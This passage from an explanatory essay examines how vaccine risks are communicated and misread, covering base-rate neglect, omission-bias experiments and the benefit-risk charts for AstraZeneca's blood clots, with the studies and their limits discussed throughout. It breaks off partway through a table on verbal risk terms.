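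People also took the figure to refer to infection, but the trial counted only people who had symptoms and a positive test. According to the FDA's page, it was not known whether the vaccine prevented infection without symptoms, and there was little evidence on whether it stopped people passing the virus on. Even writers trying to clear up the confusion made this mistake. Atkinson's fact-check describes the 95% as efficacy "against infection", and *Considerations in Understanding Vaccine Effectiveness* gives the NNT of 119 as the number of vaccinations needed to prevent one infection.

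Someone who believed that the vaccine blocked 95% of infections, permanently, would have felt cheated when vaccinated friends began to test positive.

### Most patients in hospital are vaccinated

The share of COVID-19 hospital patients who are vaccinated means little without the *base rate*, the share of the whole population that is vaccinated. Once most adults had received the vaccine, more than half of the patients in hospital with COVID-19 in many places were vaccinated, which looked like proof that the vaccine had failed.

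Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, 10 in 1,000 unvaccinated people go into hospital with COVID-19 over a winter, compared with 2 in 1,000 vaccinated people. The vaccine reduces the risk of admission by 80%. The total number of admissions depends on how many people are vaccinated.

| Share of the town vaccinated | Unvaccinated patients | Vaccinated patients | All patients | Share of patients vaccinated |
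|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 600 | 17% |
| 90% | 100 | 180 | 280 | 64% |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100% |

The share of patients who are vaccinated rises from row to row while the number of patients falls. At 90% coverage, nearly two thirds of the patients are vaccinated, yet the vaccine has kept 720 people out of hospital.

Anyone who knows both shares can calculate the vaccine's effectiveness. In the third row, there are 1.8 vaccinated patients for every unvaccinated one, but 9 vaccinated people in the town for every unvaccinated one. Dividing 1.8 by 9 gives 0.2, so a vaccinated person has a fifth of the risk of an unvaccinated person, a reduction of 80%. With real data, the calculation has to be done separately for each age group. Older people are more likely both to be vaccinated and to need a hospital bed, so combining all ages makes the vaccine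 look less effective than it is.

Defenders of the vaccines sometimes left out the base rate too. In the Reuters fact-check, the vaccine expert Paul Offit cites a study by the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, in which 99.75% of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 between 1 January and 13 April 2021 were not fully vaccinated. This figure alone doesn't show how well the vaccines worked, because hardly any Americans were fully vaccinated at the start of that period. It would imply an effectiveness of about 98% if an average of 10% of the local population had been fully vaccinated, but about 75% if only 1% had been.

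### Statistical errors in Polish Facebook posts

In *Statistical misreasoning in online content about vaccines*, Ordak (2026) looked for such errors in 597 Polish-language Facebook posts from 2023 to 2025 that used numbers to oppose or question vaccination, and sorted them into ten categories. Base-rate neglect, which includes the error about vaccinated patients, appeared in 58% of the posts. Only mistaking correlation for causation was more common, at 70%. Half of the posts gave a count of cases or complications without considering the size of the population. The median post contained four different errors.

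Confusion of relative and absolute risk appeared in 27%, but this figure doesn't measure how often people used the 0.84% argument. Ordak defines the error as reading a proportional change without its baseline, and gives the example of someone who concludes that a 100% increase in a risk after vaccination must be substantial. People who make that mistake use a relative figure to exaggerate a harm, whereas the 0.84% posts used an absolute figure to play down a benefit. Ordak thinks that relative figures for vaccine efficacy can mislead and favours absolute ones.

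The percentages are rough because Ordak did all the coding himself. Nobody knows whether a second reader would have found the same errors, and he acknowledges that his expectations may have influenced him. He found at least one mistake in every post, but he did not examine posts in favour of vaccination, so the study cannot show that opponents of vaccines reason worse about numbers than supporters do. It does suggest that correcting one figure would leave most of these posts with several other errors.

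### What hesitant Germans made of the official message

For *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues surveyed 763 adults in Germany who were reluctant to have the vaccine. In the online survey, which ran from December 2022 to February 2023, 34.7% said that politicians' and scientists' statements during the pandemic had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, 11.8% said the statements had made them more open to vaccines, and 53.5% said their opinion had not changed.

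Of the 265 people who had become more sceptical, 91% had found the communication incomprehensible. When asked for the main reason, 89 of them chose the gap between officials' claims and what then happened, and 85 chose the gap between the advertised "90% effectiveness" and the number of vaccinated people they saw catching the virus. Some of them may have misread the figure, but by then Omicron had also made it out of date. Because the figure was given without an outcome or a date, they could not tell from it why their experience differed.

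The survey does not show that poor communication caused the scepticism. Respondents were recalling how their views had changed over three years, and those who had turned against vaccines had a reason to blame the officials who promoted them. Among those whose opinion had not changed, 77% had found the communication incomprehensible too. Everyone in the sample was hesitant to begin with, so the 34.7% cannot be generalised to the public.

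The researchers then showed everyone four messages about the vaccine and asked them to rank these by trustworthiness.

| Message | Ranked most trustworthy by |
|---|---|
| Benefit as a relative figure, no harms | 29.0% |
| Benefit and harms as absolute figures | 28.3% |
| Benefit as an absolute figure, no harms | 23.6% |
| Benefit as a relative figure, harms as absolute figures | 19.1% |

The message that followed the guidelines for evidence-based health information did no better than the kind officials had mostly used. The mismatched version did worst, though it gave readers more information than the message that did best. People's stated wishes did not predict their choices very well. Of the 340 who thought information was missing, 143 most wanted detailed figures on side effects, yet about a third of them ranked first a message that left out side effects.

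Wegwarth and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the relative figure because they had heard it so often, or that they distrusted all four messages and ranked them fairly arbitrarily. They add that the fully transparent message comes first if the familiar one is left out. But 221 people had chosen the familiar message, and their second choices could change the order. These readers may also not have cared much about the format. By the third winter of the pandemic, many had made up their minds about the people giving the figures, and 57% of the sample had neither been vaccinated nor caught the virus since the previous spring.

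## The hypothetical vaccine experiment: refusing the smaller of two risks

The German survey could not separate distrust of the official figures from dislike of the vaccine itself. A hypothetical case comes closer to separating them, because the researcher sets the numbers and asks people to take them as true. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron used this method and found that many people would turn down a vaccine that kills fewer children than the disease it prevents. Researchers still disagree about why, and about whether refusing was a mistake.

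### The highest risk people would accept

The participants in Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to vaccinate* (1990) imagined having a one-year-old child in a state with epidemics of a dangerous flu. One child in 10 catches the flu and one in 100 of those dies, so it kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the flu completely, but its side effects sometimes kill. Participants saw a list of death rates for vaccinated children, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, and ticked each one at which they would still vaccinate. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would tick every rate up to 9 in 10,000.

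In one experiment with 20 people, the average limit was 5.5 in 10,000, so the average participant would vaccinate only if the vaccine was at most slightly more than half as deadly as the flu. The average limit was almost the same, at 5.8, when participants were asked whether they would support a law requiring vaccination.

Individual answers varied widely around these averages. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) wrote that in one of the 1990 experiments most people had answered well below 9. These reluctant people averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk at all, though the paper does not give their number. In the original paper, however, they had written that most participants in their studies showed no bias. The experiments establish that some people refuse the smaller risk, but not how common this is.

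Ritov and Baron also changed details of the story while keeping the flu's death rate the same.

| What participants learned | Highest acceptable vaccine deaths per 10,000, own child | The same, for a law |
|---|---|---|
| Basic story | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails, and the child dies of flu | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| The vaccine contains weakened bacteria and can itself cause the fatal flu | 5.2 | 5.5 |
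| Only 100 in 10,000 children are vulnerable to the flu | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Only 100 in 10,000 children are vulnerable to the vaccine | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with a chemical in the body as the explanation | 3.2 | 3.1 |

People tolerated more deaths from a vaccine's failure to prevent the disease than from its side effects, although the same number of deaths from either cause meant the same risk to the child. They became more reluctant to vaccinate when told that only some children were vulnerable to the side effects. That information was no use to them, because the overall risk had not changed and parents could not get a test to find out whether their child was vulnerable.

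In another experiment, 40 people were told how deadly the vaccine was and asked how deadly the flu would have to be before they would use it. For a vaccine that killed 10 in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584 in 100,000, about 260 times the vaccine's death rate. A few very high answers can inflate an average like this. Still, with the tick list, the flu death rate people required was less than twice the vaccine's, so the apparent strength of their reluctance depends heavily on how researchers ask about it.

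### Is it a mistake?

*Omission bias* means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm that follows from not acting. The word "bias" implies an error, and the argument that these participants made one has four steps:

1. The vaccine gives the child a lower chance of dying.
2. People refuse it because they would have caused a death from the vaccine, but would only have allowed a death from flu.
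3. That difference is no reason to expose the child to the larger risk.
4. People who refuse are therefore making a mistake.

In the scenario, vaccinated children have a lower chance of dying, and the case for the vaccine is even stronger if one counts the 990 children in 10,000 who would catch the flu and recover. But participants may not have accepted the scenario. A mother might think she could keep her child away from infected people, which would reduce the danger from the flu but not from the vaccine.

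The claim that people object to causing a death fits the results well, since it explains why they were more willing to accept a vaccine that failed than one that killed. Baron and Ritov add that reluctance to vaccinate shrank sharply when people learned that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway.

Moral philosophers have long disputed whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. Ritov and Baron accept that the distinction is usually a good guide, because people who do harm tend to intend it more than people who fail to prevent it. But in the vaccine story, the parent knows the odds and wishes the child well either way. Ritov and Baron ask the reader to imagine having to kill 5 people or let 10 die, all drawn at random from one population. Acting halves everyone's chance of dying, so they argue that everyone would want you to act. They reject replies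 that appeal to intuition, because its reliability is the point in dispute. A defender of the intuition could answer that their own argument assumes that only the chance of dying matters. *Nudging Immunity*, an article that argues for vaccinating children at school by default, calls the preference for not acting omission bias, but allows that the preference is not necessarily irrational and might survive careful reflection.

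People often think it wrong to kill one person to save others because the victim gains nothing from it. This objection has some force against the law, which would lead to the deaths of some children who would have survived the flu. It has little force against the parent's choice, because the same child faces both risks and is safer with the vaccine. Yet participants set nearly the same limit in both cases. If a parent believes the figures and is choosing for one child, it is hard to deny that refusing the vaccine is a mistake.

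Fear of blame or regret could explain a refusal without justifying it. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, offered people a treatment with a 15% risk for a disease with a 20% risk. In 13% of cases people chose no treatment and said they did not want to be responsible for the harm. When the treatment had the higher risk, they preferred it in only 2% of cases. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* reports that parents with a stronger omission bias expected to feel more to blame for side effects and gave vaccination a lower priority. Ritov and Baron argue that a parent who refuses for this reason is selfish, because the parent would feel the regret but the child runs the risk. Regret cannot be the whole explanation. *The omission strategy* distinguishes people's own choices from their judgements of others, and someone who condemns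 another person's harmful act has no regret of their own to avoid.

### Critics and replications

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, challenged both the finding and its name. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks of the vaccine and the disease were balanced, and a clear majority of both groups said yes. Further experiments showed how the earlier measures could make most people appear to oppose vaccination when they did not. Connolly and Reb preferred to measure people's views with a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating rather than a list of probabilities.

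Connolly and Reb found that people's intentions depended more on the regret they expected to feel than on a general preference for inaction. Some expected to regret a bad reaction and refused the vaccine, while others expected to regret a preventable illness and accepted it. Few mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choice.

A year later, Baron and Ritov (2004) replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* that the bias still appeared with better methods, but they conceded two points. The bias depended largely on whether the harm was direct or indirect, more than on whether people acted, and some people preferred to act. They argued that the bias mattered even if only a substantial minority had it, which is reasonable because a vaccination programme can fail to stop an outbreak if a minority refuses.

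Later work supports a moderate effect that is clearer in moral judgements than in choices. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated an experiment by Spranca and colleagues about a tennis player whose opponent is allergic to the salad dressing. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another he keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. In the original, 10 of 33 people thought recommending it was worse, and none thought keeping quiet was worse. Jamison and colleagues showed each of 313 Americans only one ending, so nobody could compare them, and participants still rated the recommendation as more immoral, by about 0.45 standard deviations. But they thought the player would feel slightly more regret after keeping quiet, the opposite of what earlier researchers had assumed.

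That experiment is about a man who wants to do harm, so it is weak evidence about parents. A 2022 meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 21 samples and also found an average effect of 0.45, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame, and there were some signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished.

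Cantarella, Cantarella and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in medical decision-making*, tested whether people treat the same risk differently when it comes from a vaccine. In June 2021 they asked 748 people in the UK, with an average age of 29, how likely they were to take each of four medicines: vaccines against COVID-19 and flu, a treatment for COVID-19 and a treatment for high cholesterol. The side-effect figures were the same for all four. People generally preferred the lower risk, but the number of reported side effects influenced them more when the medicine was a vaccine. Much of this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's attitudes to vaccination and anxiety about illness. Taking a cholesterol pill is also an action, so a general dislike of acting cannot explain the difference.

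### Does omission bias predict real refusal?

Two surveys suggest that omission bias is linked to real vaccination decisions. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues wrote to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had refused it for their children or said they would. Refusers were more likely to think that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. They were also more likely to show omission bias on test questions, even among people with the same beliefs about the danger.

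DiBonaventura and Chapman (2008), in *Do Decision Biases Predict Bad Decisions?*, asked 270 university staff whether they had accepted a free flu vaccine at work. The staff also considered a hypothetical disease that they had a 10% chance of catching, and a vaccine against it that could also cause it. Those who refused this vaccine when its risk of causing the disease was 9% or less were less likely to have had the flu vaccine.

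Both surveys relied on self-reports, and neither can show that the bias caused the refusal. The 2026 results suggest that an existing dislike of vaccines may affect how people answer a question about a hypothetical one.

### Other intuitions that enlarge a small risk

The psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to rate many hazards on qualities such as how controllable, voluntary or well understood they were. Two dimensions explained most of the pattern in the ratings. *Dread* covers risks that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, and *unknown risk* covers those that are hard to observe and poorly understood. In 1987, Slovic published a ranking of 30 activities and technologies by risk in *Science*. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first and vaccinations last, while experts ranked them 20th and 25th.

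Vaccines in general did not inspire much dread in Slovic's ratings, though a particular side effect can, as the rare clots after AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine did. The ratings measured how risky things seemed, not whether anyone refused a vaccine. The closest evidence on unfamiliarity comes from Ritov and Baron's experiment, where people became more reluctant to vaccinate when they knew that some children were especially vulnerable but not which ones, although those answers were also hypothetical.

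People who use the affect heuristic judge risk and benefit by the good or bad feeling something gives them. They tend to rate whatever they like as beneficial and safe, and whatever they dislike as useless and dangerous, even though many activities with high benefits also have high risks. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues tested this in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000). Students rated technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risk or the benefit, and rated them again. Students who read that a technology was very useful tended to lower their rating of its risk, although the text didn't mention risk. Similarly, students who read that the risk was low tended to raise their rating of the benefit. In a separate experiment, the inverse link between the risk and benefit ratings was stronger when students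 had to answer quickly.

The experiments measured opinions of technologies, so they don't show that a bad feeling about a vaccine makes people refuse it. They do make the whooping cough survey harder to interpret, since parents may believe the vaccine is dangerous because they dislike it. Correcting that belief might not remove the dislike.

When an outcome is vivid, its probability can matter less. *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks* (Heard and Rakow, 2022) describes an experiment in which people said what they would pay to avoid a loss. To avoid losing $20, the median person would pay $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, the median person would pay $7 if the chance was 1% and $10 if it was 99%. People would pay far more to avoid a small chance of a shock than its probability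 justified.

Heard and Rakow found a milder version of the effect with realistic health information. They showed 85 students identical graphs of relative risk, labelled either as lung cancer from smoking or as car crashes from speeding. The students rated cancer as the greater risk, and their ratings for cancer rose less than those for crashes as the risk went up. In a second study with 100 people, the effect was clear in those who read a single sentence but not in those who saw a graph. The study was too small to show that the two formats differed.

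None of this work measured refusal. People also take small probabilities into account. In a survey of 1,000 Americans in August 2020 (*Influence of a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness and safety profile on vaccination acceptance*), fewer would accept a vaccine with a serious reaction rate of 1 in 100,000 than one with a rate of 1 in a million.

**Preference for the natural.** DiBonaventura and Chapman also offered their university staff a choice between two chemically identical medicines, one extracted from a herb and the other made in a laboratory. Many preferred the herbal one, and they too were less likely to have accepted the free flu vaccine. This is better evidence than there is for dread or affect, because the researchers asked about a real decision, but it is still a correlation. A preference for natural things could make an infection seem more acceptable than an injection, or it could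 be common among people who distrust medicine for other reasons.

A drug may make a sick patient feel better, but a vaccinated child was already healthy and, if the vaccine works, stays healthy. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* points out that the benefits are therefore visible only across a population, while a harm, real or alleged, happens to a particular person. The oral polio vaccine shows how this affects blame. According to Ritov and Baron, it was safer overall than the injected one but occasionally caused polio, and its maker had been held liable in court. Nobody had sued the maker of the injected vaccine, which sometimes failed to prevent the disease.

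Ritov and Baron's experiment gives little support to the idea that parents recoil from giving a child the germ itself. When Ritov and Baron explained that the vaccine contained weakened bacteria and could cause the fatal flu, the limit dropped only from 5.5 to 5.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With only 20 participants, though, the experiment could not exclude a modest effect. The invented vaccine in the university survey could also cause the disease it prevented, and people who rejected it were more likely to reject the real one, but the survey had no version with a different side effect for comparison.

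### When the comparison does not persuade

Health officials often argue that a disease is far more dangerous than its vaccine, but this supports only the first step of the argument against refusal, that the vaccine gives the child better odds. An ethics blog from the Oxford Uehiro Centre imagines a parent who accepts that measles kills orders of magnitude more often than the vaccine causes severe side effects, but who still hesitates because vaccinating is an action they would take themselves. Repeating the figures will not help, since the parent already believes them. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* of vaccine information is consistent with this example. If omission bias doesn't change how people understand the facts, it probably affects how they choose.

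The comparison should still persuade most people, because the invented vaccine was far worse than any real one. Ritov and Baron modelled their story on a whooping cough vaccine that they believed caused permanent injury in one dose out of 310,000. A parent who would accept 5 deaths from a vaccine to prevent 10 from a disease would easily accept the whooping cough vaccine. The comparison will not persuade parents who accept no risk at all from a vaccine. It is also weaker where vaccination has made a disease rare, since an unvaccinated child may have little chance of catching it as long as others keep vaccinating. A workshop report from the US National Academies also suggests that people might overestimate very small risks from vaccines, in which case a side effect in one child in a million would seem more likely than it is.

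Connolly and Reb (2012), in *Towards Interactive, Internet-based Decision Aid for Vaccination Decisions*, argue that giving people better information will not do by itself. They found that some participants accepted the vaccine because they imagined how they would feel if their refusal led to an illness. This suggests that, besides giving information, a doctor could ask a hesitant parent to imagine both bad outcomes, not only the one that would follow from the injection. Their experiments measured intentions, so they could not show whether this would change what parents do.

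## The AstraZeneca vaccine and blood clots: comparing a rare harm with the disease

In March 2021, European governments faced a real decision like the hypothetical one in Ritov and Baron's flu vaccine experiments. AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, also sold as Vaxzevria, could cause blood clots in unusual places, such as the veins of the brain, together with a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Roughly one vaccinated person in 100,000 developed this condition, which could be fatal. To put that risk in context, officials compared it with the illness the vaccine prevented. The benefit clearly outweighed the risk for most adults, but the two were close for people in their twenties.

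### Spring 2021

On 11 March, Denmark suspended the vaccine for 14 days after reports of severe blood clots, including one in a person who had died. According to the Danish Health Authority's *Vaccination with the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca is put on hold* (2021), it was too early to conclude that the vaccine was responsible. *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, a study of 28 European countries, lists 17 EU members that had suspended the vaccine by 16 March, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain.

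On 18 March 2021, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, finished a preliminary review of the vaccine. Its safety committee found that the benefits still outweighed the risks despite a possible link to rare clots (EMA, *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca*, 2021). Most of the countries that had suspended the vaccine resumed using it within hours. On 7 April, EMA announced that the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect (*AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine*, 2021).

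On the same day, the JCVI (2021), which advises the British government on vaccination, recommended that healthy adults under 30 have a different vaccine if one was available. A week later Denmark dropped AstraZeneca's vaccine from its programme altogether. On 7 May the JCVI extended its advice to people in their thirties.

Meanwhile, estimates of the risk were rising, so a figure that was accurate in March was badly out of date by May. A UK government document gives 30 British cases up to 24 March, or 1.7 per million doses. By 28 April there were 242, or 10.5 per million, according to the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *JCVI advises on COVID-19 vaccine for people aged under 40*. Some of the sixfold rise in the rate came from doctors reporting earlier cases once they knew what to look for.

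The regulators also disagreed about who was at risk. Technology Networks' *Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine* reported that the British regulator saw more cases among younger people, whereas the EMA, with 222 cases among 34 million vaccinations, thought its data could not yet show an effect of age or sex.

### The Winton Centre's charts

The best-known comparison from that spring is *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), a set of charts by the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that worked on presenting evidence. For each age group, the charts compare the number of intensive care (ICU) admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks with the number of serious clots it would cause. The three charts assume different levels of infection: 2 new infections a day per 10,000 people (roughly the UK in March 2021), 6 (February) and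 20 (the peak of the second wave).

| Age | Serious clots per 100,000 vaccinated | ICU admissions prevented per 100,000, low infection | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |
| 70–79 | 0.2 | 9.1 | 26.7 | not shown |

Both columns of each chart are absolute figures with the same denominator, so the charts avoid mismatched framing. The benefit comes from a short calculation:

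ICU admissions prevented = infections over 16 weeks × share of infections that lead to intensive care × 0.8

The 0.8 is the vaccine's assumed efficacy against ICU admission, which is the same at every age. The share that leads to intensive care comes from hospital data for each age group. The Winton Centre took the clot rates from cases reported to the British regulator by 31 March and smoothed them because some age bands had very few cases.

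The benefit, measured by intensive care admissions, drops after age 70 even though COVID-19 grows more dangerous with age. Doctors probably sent fewer very old patients to intensive care, so this measure understates how much the vaccine helped them.

### Ages 20 to 29

At the March level of infection, about 2,240 of every 100,000 people would catch the virus in 16 weeks. Among people in their twenties, one of those 2,240 would need intensive care, a baseline risk of 1 in 100,000. A vaccine that prevents 80% of admissions lowers that risk to 0.2 per 100,000, an absolute risk reduction (ARR) of 0.8. In a million people of that age, the vaccine would therefore keep 8 out of intensive care and give 11 a serious clot. Pharmaceutical Technology's *AstraZeneca Vaccine and Blood Clots* reports that Jonathan Van-Tam, the deputy chief medical officer, read out the figures for this age group at a press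 briefing on 7 April. Full Fact pointed out that both risks were extremely small. Still, a healthy 25-year-old who turned the vaccine down that month was not necessarily showing omission bias, because on this count the vaccine was the larger risk.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. The risk of a clot comes once, soon after the injection, while the protection continues. If infections had stayed at the March level, the benefit would have equalled the harm after about 22 weeks. If they had risen to about 3 per 10,000 a day, it would have done so within 16 weeks. At the second-wave peak, the benefit was six times as large as the harm. The charts also leave out hospital stays without intensive care, long COVID and the infections that vaccination prevents in other people.

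Other omissions make the vaccine look safer. The charts treat one clot as equivalent to one ICU admission, but the clots were often fatal. The figures in Technology Networks, about one case in 250,000 people and one death in a million, imply that about a quarter of the patients died. The clot rate for people in their twenties was based on a handful of reports, and the overall British rate rose steeply in the following weeks.

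The Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021) presented new charts in May, when British infections had fallen to 0.6 per 10,000 a day. Scaling down the April figures to match gives about 0.8 ICU admissions prevented per 100,000 people in their thirties, the same as April's estimate of their clot risk. Benefit and harm were now closely balanced for this age group, as they had been for people in their twenties. The JCVI raised its age limit the next day.

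For the May charts, the designers also replaced April's circles with another symbol so that readers would not confuse the old data with the new. They listed on the image itself the benefits and harms that the charts left out, since a chart shared online loses the text around it.

### Different decisions from the same figures

In the Danish Health Authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca*, its director, Søren Brostrøm, said that Denmark basically agreed with EMA's assessment and understood why other countries might keep using the vaccine. But Denmark had the epidemic under control, had other vaccines and had already vaccinated many of its older people. Those still waiting were younger and less likely to become severely ill. Brostrøm added that he would not have hesitated to use the vaccine in the middle of a violent outbreak.

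EMA and Denmark compared the AstraZeneca vaccine with different alternatives. EMA approves a vaccine if its benefits outweigh its risks for someone who might be exposed to the virus, which means comparing vaccination with no vaccination. It left national authorities to consider supply and the state of the epidemic. Denmark compared the vaccine with a short wait for a different one, so even a tiny risk of clots mattered a lot.

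Britain relied much more on AstraZeneca's vaccine and took a position between the two. JCVI's *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021) made its advice for people in their thirties depend on infections staying low, other vaccines being available and the vaccination programme not slowing down. If any of these conditions worsened, any authorised vaccine would be better for this age group than none. Authorities in Canada and elsewhere in Europe set the age limit at 50, 55 or 60, according to *JCVI COVID-19 vaccination question and answers* (2021).

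The charts also defined "low" infection differently. The Winton Centre's chart used about 2,240 infections per 100,000 people over 16 weeks. EMA's *Annex to Vaxzevria Art.5.3* (2021), whose charts were modelled on the Winton Centre's, used 55 a month, or about 200 over the same period. Australia's guide for the public, *COVID-19 vaccination weighing up the potential benefits against risk of harm* (2021), used 29. Part of the gap arises because the British rate came from a survey designed to find unreported infections. Even so, readers could not assume that the conclusion of a "low" chart in one country applied in another.

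Later evidence supports EMA's judgment that the vaccine's benefits outweighed the clot risk. *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit* (Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by EMA, estimated that this was true for every age group over 2021 as a whole. The size of the benefit is doubtful. The paper's summary gives 184 ICU admissions prevented per 100,000 doses, but the scale on its chart by age stops at 60, and an average can't be higher than every group in it. The study also compares giving AstraZeneca's vaccine with not giving it, so it can't show whether Denmark was wrong to give people a different vaccine.

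### Confidence in this vaccine and in others

The most striking finding comes from Luxembourg and its border regions, where an online survey happened to be running when EMA made its announcement at 5 p.m. on 18 March. In *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022) compared people who answered shortly before the announcement with people who answered shortly after it. They estimate that the share willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine had fallen to about a third before the announcement, then rose by almost 50 percentage points to about 80%.

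The estimated effect is believable in direction but not in size. The main estimate rests on about 130 people who answered near the time of the announcement, and its margin of error runs from 21 to 83 points. The respondents chose to take part, and two thirds were women. The survey also can't separate the effect of EMA's announcement from the effect of 15 governments deciding to resume vaccination within hours.

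A Dutch study found no such collapse. De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, surveyed people shortly before the Dutch suspension and again just after vaccination resumed, with 2,628 responses. Willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19 did not change significantly, while trust in the government's campaign fell by 0.2 on a five-point scale. The two studies may be compatible, because a sharp dip that ended with the EMA's announcement would have occurred between the two Dutch surveys.

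The Dutch respondents were less willing to take AstraZeneca's vaccine than COVID-19 vaccines in general, by 0.7 points on the same scale, even after EMA's reassurance. Some of that gap may predate the clot reports. According to *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, Deiana and colleagues found that the suspension changed people's behaviour in Italy, moving them from AstraZeneca's vaccine towards Pfizer's, and that the shift was larger in regions where people had searched Google more for side effects.

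In these countries, the damage to vaccination in general seems to have been small or brief, but the damage to the AstraZeneca vaccine outlasted the suspension. It is unclear how much longer it lasted because the surveys ended within weeks. People could easily switch because other vaccines were available. A similar scare about the only available vaccine might have turned them away from vaccination itself.

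### Road deaths and "very low risk"

Officials and journalists also compared the clots with everyday dangers. Technology Networks, for instance, likened the one-in-a-million chance of dying from a clot to the risk of a 250-mile road trip. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* (Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such comparisons work. In the summer of 2021, the researchers described a hypothetical vaccine with a small risk of serious clots to 8,998 adults in the US and the UK and asked whether they would take it. Some participants saw the risk only as a number. Others also saw the label "very low risk", a comparison with deaths on the road or from COVID-19, or both.

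| Added to the number | Change in the share who would take the vaccine | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| "Very low risk" | +3.0 points | 1.0 to 4.9 |
| Road deaths | +2.4 points | 0.001 to 4.7 |
| COVID-19 deaths | +0.8 points | −1.6 to 3.2 |
| "Very low risk" and road deaths | +6.1 points | 2.8 to 9.5 |

About 65% would have taken the vaccine without these additions. The researchers had expected the comparison with COVID-19 to work best, because the disease killed far more Americans in 2020 than road accidents did (170 per 100,000 against 12) and the vaccine prevented it. They suggest that people had a better feel for road deaths. The data are only weak evidence that the road comparison worked better, since the margins of error for the two comparisons overlap a great deal and the effect of the road comparison barely differs from zero. The researchers had not planned the analysis behind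 the 6.1 points in advance.

Presenting the comparison in relative rather than absolute terms made no clear difference. The sample was young (more than two thirds of the Americans were 30 or under), and many participants had probably already been vaccinated and were asked to imagine they had not. The trial measured intentions and perceived safety, not behaviour.

The label "very low risk" adds only the writer's judgement to the number, and in this trial it influenced more people than either comparison did alone. That suits a campaign to get people vaccinated, but a 25-year-old weighing 1.1 clots against 0.8 ICU admissions would learn from the label only that the clots were rare, not that the admissions were even rarer.

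The trial did not test a comparison with other medicines. The vaccine's clots were far more often fatal than those caused by the contraceptive pill, most of which are ordinary clots that doctors can treat. Comparing only the number of clots would still make the vaccine look safe, because a woman's yearly clot risk on the pill, as European regulators estimated it in 2013, is at least 50 times the risk from the vaccine.

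A comparison can seem dismissive when it leaves out the choice a person has. Comparing the vaccine's clot risk with the risk of a 250-mile drive gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't explain why someone can't have Pfizer's vaccine instead. Similarly, the 1995 comparison with pregnancy left out the option some women had of switching to an older pill. The Winton Centre acknowledged this problem and told readers that an equally effective vaccine without the clot risk might be the better choice if they could have it immediately. This argument rests on individual cases, because Sudharsanan and colleagues did not ask whether people felt the comparisons dismissed their worries.

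### "Common", "rare" and nine in ten

Most people learn about side effects from leaflets that describe the risk in words such as "rare". The European Commission gave these words fixed meanings in 1998. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials that compared the words with numbers. Participants read a short leaflet, almost always about a drug they imagined taking, and estimated how likely its side effects were.

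| Word | Official meaning | How much higher the average estimate was with the word than with a number |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 32 points |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 35 points |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 11 points |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 points |

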